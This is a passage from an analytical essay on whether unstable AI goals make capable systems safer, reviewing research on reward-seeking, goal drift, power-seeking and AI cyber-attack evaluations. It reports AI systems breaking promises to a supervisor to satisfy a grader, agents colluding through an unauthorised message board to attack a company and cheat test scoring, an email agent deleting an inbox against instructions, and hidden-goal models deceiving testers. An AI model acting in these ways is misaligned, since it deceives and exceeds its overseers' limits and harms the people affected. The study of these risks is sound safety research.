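It is hard to tell from a model's behaviour whether it is trying to please the grader. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that cares about the grader and one that cares about the developers will act the same.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run aimed only at capability, with no safety training, and trained two copies of each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

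Next, they put the copies in a situation where finishing a coding task required breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The documents have to describe two parties who disagree, because in preliminary tests, models that learned about only one party's preference tended to assume the others shared it. A model might therefore have followed the grader to please its users.

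Højmark and colleagues also used trivial choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, on average across 14 sets of coding tasks. Training made comparatively little difference when the conflict was between users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. The change therefore seems specific to the grader, although its size varied between sets of tasks.

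These measurements cover only a few versions of one model in coding tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Reward-seeking may therefore depend on how much of this training a model gets, or on details of the training that nobody has identified yet.

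If the o3 result is right, training made the model's behaviour depend more on the grader's approval across a range of tasks. That is a step towards a stable goal, but it doesn't make behaviour stable in the ordinary sense. The later version of o3 kept its promise 91 per cent of the time or broke it 87 per cent of the time, depending on what it had read about the grader. Someone who didn't know about the grader would conclude that the model had no settled attitude to honesty.

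It also isn't clear that the grader's approval was a final goal. A model might want it for its own sake, or to avoid retraining and protect some other goal, and Højmark and colleagues deliberately chose a definition that covers both. Measurements of error-incoherence don't help here, because they record how much a model's mistakes vary, not what it was aiming at.

Developers can also use training to spread traits they want. OpenAI found that using reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios to train beneficial traits also improved models' behaviour in areas outside the training, and that the improvement persisted when people tried to undermine it. Selection can therefore stabilise good dispositions as well as bad ones, depending on which correlate with reward.

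### Preventing one change can cause another

Learning is necessary for competence, but it can change an agent's goals. In the 2018 book chapter *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, Herd, Read and colleagues describe four ways this can happen.

| Type of change | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation drift | The agent comes to want something new | Someone learns to like mushrooms |
| Representation drift | It still has the same goal but understands the world differently | Someone decides that cows count as pets and should have the same protection |
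| Motivation hacking | It edits its own motives so that they are easier to satisfy | Someone has a device implanted that produces permanent ecstasy |
| Representation hacking | It arranges to perceive success where there is none | An agent that values rabbits simulates them instead of looking after real ones |

People's motives drift because whatever regularly leads to a reward, such as money, tends to become rewarding itself. Designers could prevent this in a machine by giving it fixed goals and never letting anything else acquire value. But then representation drift becomes a bigger problem. An agent built to make diamonds may define "diamond" in terms of carbon atoms, and may no longer know how to apply that definition once it learns about quarks. Nobody yet has an adequate definition of a goal like human happiness.

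Herd and colleagues think that people cope with representation drift because their motives can spread. For example, a Christian who helps the poor in order to follow God's word may lose her faith but keep helping them, because she has come to value helping for its own sake. They connect this with Loosemore's proposal that a great many concepts should carry motivational value, so that a change in the meaning of one hardly affects the system's overall motivation.

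This supports Loosemore up to a point, since it gives a reason to expect a system with many motives to survive changes in its beliefs that would disorient a system with one. But the mechanism that protects the believer's charity also lets people acquire entirely new passions, including stamp collecting and drugs. So Loosemore's design may be good at keeping its motives through a change of belief but not at keeping out new ones. Wang's greenhouse system had the same problem when watering outlasted its purpose.

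The Gandhi argument applies when an agent can edit its own motives. Someone who chooses by their present goals will refuse the ecstasy device because those goals would go unfulfilled, while someone who chooses the option with the most expected total reward will accept it. An agent is therefore safe from motivation hacking only if it predicts the results of its actions in detail and judges them by its current goals. That takes far more computation than relying on a learned sense of what has been rewarding before, and people seem to do it for only some of their decisions. Herd and colleagues suggest that an agent could use the quick method to direct its thoughts and the slow one to choose its actions, though this wouldn't stop it from simulating rabbits.

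The account is theoretical. It is based on examples and on research into how people and animals learn, so it gives reasons to expect these trade-offs in an AI but no estimate of their size.

### Letting goals change slowly

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel doubts that anyone can keep a machine that redesigns itself from changing its goals. In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024), he argues that if some parts of a machine can't change, the other parts will often develop ways around them. The machine might also persuade or bribe somebody to change the supposedly unchangeable parts.

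Goertzel would instead give the machine a metagoal, a goal about how its other goals may change. One type of metagoal steers the machine towards a state in which further redesigns leave its goals almost the same. Another lets its goals keep changing, but only at a modest pace. Goertzel calls this moderated goal evolution, and suggests a machine could allow it when conditions seem suitable and go back to keeping its goals fixed when things are too uncertain.

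The mathematics for the first type comes from the contraction mapping theorem. Let F be the rule that turns one version of the machine into the next, and let d be the distance between two versions. If there is a number c below 1 such that

d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ c × d(x, y)

for every pair of versions x and y, then repeated redesign always leads to the same end point, which F leaves unchanged. Goertzel applies this to probabilities over all the states a machine could be in, but a single number is enough to show how it works. Say x is the weight that a machine gives to helping people, between 0 and 1, and each redesign changes it to 0.5x + 0.3.

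| Redesigns | Machine that starts at 0.9 | Machine that starts at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Both machines become stable, but the one that started at 0.9 loses a third of its concern for people in the process. The theorem guarantees that the goals will eventually stop changing, but they may end up different from the original ones. If the makers want the original goals to survive, they have to choose a rule that leads to those goals, which requires knowing how to describe them.

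Goertzel calls the proofs rough sketches and expects no general solution to the problem. The proposal is therefore an incomplete derivation about machines that meet certain conditions, and a conjecture that real machines could be made to meet them.

Even with a speed limit on change, small steps add up. If each redesign can lower the weight on helping people by at most 0.01, the weight can still fall from 0.9 to 0.1 in 80 redesigns. The machine's makers would have more than six years to notice at one redesign a month, but a little over three days at one an hour.

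## Would unstable goals make a capable system safe?

Whether a capable AI with unstable goals is safe depends largely on how long a goal has to last for the system to do harm. A driver who forgets where she is going, for example, can still run somebody over. This section assumes that an AI can be both capable and unstable, since people and AI models can be very capable at some things while their goals waver, and it leaves aside how long the instability would last. Loosemore's argument avoids the problem because it holds that a machine this confused would never become capable.

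### How long does a harmful goal have to last?

Some harms take a single action, such as deleting a mailbox or sending money to the wrong account. Others take hours or days of work on one task, such as breaking into a company's computers. To gather power secretly, an AI would need a plan that spans many sessions. A session is one continuous run, and the system usually starts afresh after each one.

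| Would it prevent the harm? | A single action | One task of hours or days | A plan over many sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable interpretation | No, and it may cause the harm | Only if a new reading derails the work | Often, unless precise notes fix the reading |
| Goal loss | No, and losing a restriction may cause the harm | Often, unless something restores the goal | Usually, unless notes or other agents preserve the goal |
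| Inconsistent preferences | No | Rarely | Sometimes, if sessions work against one another |
| Change of final goal | Only if it comes before the action | Only if it comes before the task ends | Usually, but the system may keep what it has gained |

Inconsistent preferences matter little within one task because the assignment settles most of the choices. An agent might give conflicting answers about which painting to save from a fire and still be very good at finding bugs in a program.

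For changes of final goal, what matters is how often they happen compared with the length of the task. If they come at random moments, on average once every τ hours, the chance of getting through t hours without one is

e^(−t/τ)

Suppose an agent's final goal changes once every 30 days on average. It has a 98 per cent chance of keeping the same goal through a 15-hour task and a 94 per cent chance through a 43-hour one, but only about a 1 in 200,000 chance of keeping it for a year. This agent would almost certainly fail to carry out a year-long plot, but its changing goals would rarely stop it from finishing a task that takes a weekend.

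Instability can cause a harmful plan to fail, but it can also undermine the restrictions on a system, as when Summer Yue's email agent lost her instruction to wait. Suppose an agent has a 1 per cent chance each day of ignoring a rule against spending money without permission. Over 100 days, the chance that it breaks the rule at least once is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. If the agent were instead carrying out a secret 100-day plan that any lapse would ruin, the same daily chance of a lapse would give the plan a 63 per cent chance of failing.

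### Breaking into a network in a day

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) provides evidence about tasks lasting a day or two. The institute, a research organisation within the UK government, asked three OpenAI models to break into Zero Energy, a simulated company network. The network's designers gave it stronger security than an earlier test network and didn't deliberately leave a way in.

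Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |

The test conditions favoured the models. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that the testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't reflect what the public versions would do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a mistake in the setup gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A real company might have noticed the intrusion and stopped it.

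The testers also supplied the goal, so the results aren't evidence that either model would decide on its own to attack a company. The results don't show whether the models' goals are stable from month to month, either. But they do show that a model can pursue a harmful goal for long enough to achieve it, and a change of goal the following week wouldn't undo the damage.

Inconsistency between attempts offers little protection when an attacker can easily retry. In April 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview had taken over an easier simulated network in three of ten attempts. The attack had 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a person about 20 hours, and the model completed 22 of them on average. If each attempt has an independent 30 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83 per cent in five attempts and 97 per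 cent in ten. Real attackers couldn't always count on these odds, because a failed attempt might alert the defenders.

### Why instability might still lower the risk

The argument that unstable goals would make a capable system safe is stronger for harms that require long plans. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) questions whether capable AI systems would pursue goals in the single-minded way that makes them dangerous. A perfect utility maximiser has a reason to control anything that would increase its utility, which is potentially everything. But a system can be good at bringing about some result without taking every opportunity to do so. Grace calls such systems "weak pseudo-agents".

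Grace gives the example of a machine that tidies a house by following a huge number of simple rules, such as "if you are in the hallway, move north". It might do the job reliably, but it wouldn't look for strange new ways to get a tidy house, and nothing in it would push it to become more single-minded. Grace also imagines AI systems that plan and forecast to make Walmart as profitable as possible, but never try to manipulate everybody's brains, because they don't behave that way. Businesses might prefer such systems, just as employers often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

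This is a good reason to doubt that every useful AI will seek power, but it has less to do with instability than it might seem. The house-tidying machine could behave in exactly the same way for fifty years. It is fairly safe because it considers so few ways of achieving its goals, not because its goals keep changing. The models that broke into Zero Energy were less limited, since they found routes that nobody had planted for them.

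Grace also argues that danger requires long-term goals. Someone who cares mostly about winning the timed chess game they are playing shouldn't spend that time earning money to invest in better chess-playing. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes a similar point about a machine that fetches coffee. The machine can't fetch the coffee if it is destroyed, so it has a reason to survive, but only until the coffee arrives.

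However, how long an agent holds a goal is different from how far ahead the goal reaches. A chess player may, for decades, want to win each day's game. An unstable agent might have the opposite combination and care about the next thousand years, but only for an hour. If it could do something drastic and irreversible within that hour, it would have a reason to hurry, especially if it expected to lose interest.

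A secret plan also needs many sessions or copies of a system to cooperate, or at least not to reveal it. Suppose 50 copies know about a plan and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of having goals that lead it to tell somebody. The chance that all 50 keep it secret is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent. If all 50 reliably had the same goals, the plan could stay secret indefinitely.

An incident in July 2026 makes this less reassuring. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how OpenAI agents spent several days attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to try to cheat the automated scoring of a test. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents separate, but they coordinated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 agents joined the attack, and the projects on the board outlasted many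 of the agents working on them. No single agent had to remember the goal throughout, because new ones could read what earlier ones had written.

These agents had similar assignments, though, so they had little to disagree about. The incident shows that a plan can survive when individual agents come and go, but not that it could survive if the agents' goals kept changing.

In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) replied that existing work already addresses Grace's objections, or that the objections don't apply to a slightly different version of the argument for AI risk. One such version does not require the AI to have a long-lived final goal.

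### Different goals, the same subgoals

Suppose an agent wants to write an encyclopedia of chess in January, map the seabed in February and design bridges in March. All three projects go faster with more computers. If the agent buys computers in January, it will still have them in February, so its power can grow even though its final goal doesn't last.

Whether this happens depends on how quickly an investment pays off. Say the agent can spend five days acquiring a second computer, which then doubles its speed. If its current goal will last T days, it can do T days' work without the computer or 2(T − 5) with it. Buying the computer is worthwhile if

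2(T − 5) > T

which means that T has to be more than ten. With a goal that lasts 30 days, the agent gets 50 days' work done instead of 30. With one that lasts eight days, it gets only six done instead of eight, so it shouldn't bother.

That calculation assumes the agent knows its goal will change. If it wrongly expects to keep its goal for a year, it will buy the computer even though the goal lasts only eight days, and the computer will then be available for pursuing its next goal. Instability therefore does less to discourage an agent from gathering resources when the agent doesn't expect it.

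*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that arguments from instrumental convergence usually assume a single overriding goal. It argues that an agent obsessed with one goal could never leave a small niche, because truly intelligent agents have to be flexible and opportunistic. That may be right about intelligence, but the agent with the monthly projects is flexible and still wants computers for the same reason that many people with changing ambitions want money.

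One of the usual subgoals, preserving the current goal, does change when the agent's goal changes. In January the agent would want to keep caring about chess, and in February about the seabed. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes that a rational agent must preserve its goals, but its objection doesn't affect the reasons for gathering resources or staying in operation.

It is less clear how much these shared subgoals matter. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, represents ignorance about an agent's final goal by choosing a utility function at random, then asks which options most such functions favour. Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but concludes that it may not help much with prediction. Often nobody can tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing its goal. For example,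 a laboratory and a newspaper are useful for different things. The claim is more useful for predicting the behaviour of an agent with a good chance of getting nearly absolute power, since that would help with almost any goal.

An agent that doesn't know what it will want next year is in much the same position as Tarsney's outside observer. If it cares about satisfying its future goals, whatever they turn out to be, it has a reason to keep its options open, just as people have a reason to save for retirement before they've planned it. It doesn't have this reason if it cares only about its present goal.

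In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow also supposes that an agent's desires are random, and finds that a rational agent would still lean towards choices that leave less to chance and choices that preserve its desires. But as Tarsney notes, Gallow doesn't think most agents would tend to seek power. *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* adds that any such tendency depends on how an AI makes its decisions, so we can't derive it from facts about the world alone. For example, an agent that never looks for better means to its ends won't notice that more computers would help.

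An agent might not pursue power even if power would be useful to it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, writes that he has plenty of uses for a bank's money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law. Anyone arguing that AI agents would disempower humanity would have to show that the agents would want power enough to override everything else they cared about. Thorstad doubts that the leading arguments show this.

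This is a strong objection to the claim that almost any capable AI would try to take over, but it is more reassuring when the agent's other values are stable. An agent that respects the law on all but one day of the year might still rob a bank on that day. An agent with changing goals could therefore gather resources for harmless reasons and still have them when it stopped caring about the harm it did.

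### Accidents and unreliable tests

Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal. Their prediction rests partly on their disputed measurements of error-incoherence. Even if they are right, accidents can be serious. For example, an AI that controlled a chemical plant could cause an explosion without having that as a goal.

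An erratic system is probably less dangerous than an equally capable one that steadily wants to cause harm. An AI that opened the wrong valve by mistake would probably have no reason to hide this or to stop people from closing it, while one that opened the valve on purpose might do both. But an erratic system may still be much more dangerous than one that steadily wants to avoid harm.

Erratic behaviour also makes testing less informative. If a system mishandles a certain request every time, a tester who tries the request once will find the fault. If it does so once in every thousand attempts, a hundred tests have less than a 10 per cent chance of revealing the fault, and the tester would need about 3,000 tests for a 95 per cent chance. If users then made the request a million times, they could expect about a thousand failures.

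More tests can solve this problem as long as the system's tendencies stay the same. They help less if its final goal changes, because tests from March may reveal little about its goal in June. Testers would also have to find out what makes its goals change, or keep testing it while people use it.

Unstable goals make ordinary faults harder to find, but they may also make it harder for a system to keep deceiving its testers. An AI with a hidden goal would have to behave well whenever testers might be watching, and one slip could give it away. If it had a 1 per cent chance of slipping in each of 500 tests, its chance of passing all of them without a slip would be less than 1 per cent.

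### What can a developer infer from inconsistency?

Suppose a developer gives an agent the same assignment 20 times and it does something different in several of the runs. She can't rely on a single successful test. If she can check the results before they take effect, a second attempt should sometimes help. If the agent keeps abandoning its goal within an hour, even with its usual notes and task lists, it probably won't carry out a plan that takes a month.

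She can't conclude that the agent's goals are unstable. It might have the same goal every time but choose different means, or the instruction might be ambiguous. The later version of o3, for instance, may have been pursuing the grader's approval both when it kept its promise and when it broke it.

Nor does she learn whether the agent's usual behaviour is good. Suppose three copies of an agent vote on what to do, and each independently has a 30 per cent chance of choosing a harmful option. The chance that at least two of them choose it is

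3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ ≈ 22 per cent

so voting helps. If each copy has a 60 per cent chance of choosing it, the chance of a harmful decision rises to about 65 per cent. Voting makes the system more consistent in both cases, but in the second it makes the system more consistently harmful.

Exam-like tests may hide this problem. Hägele and colleagues divide a model's consistent error into the gap between what the model does and what its training rewarded, and the gap between what its training rewarded and what its developers wanted. They believe the second gap was negligible in their tests, where the right answer was usually clear. But they worry that it could become the main source of error in tasks with badly specified goals, as more capable models make fewer mistakes of the other kinds. For example, if an agent were rewarded for closing customers' complaints, a more capable version might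 close them very reliably without solving the customers' problems.

The developer also can't assume the inconsistency will last after she releases the agent. A customer could give it better notes, run several copies and choose the best result, or replace the model with a newer one. GPT-5.6 Sol never got through Zero Energy, but its successors got through it in every completed run. Anyone relying on the older model's failures for safety would have needed a new plan within months.

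Some precautions don't depend on whether an agent's goals are stable. If Yue's mail server had required her to press a button before it deleted anything, the agent could not have emptied her inbox on its own, even after forgetting her instruction.
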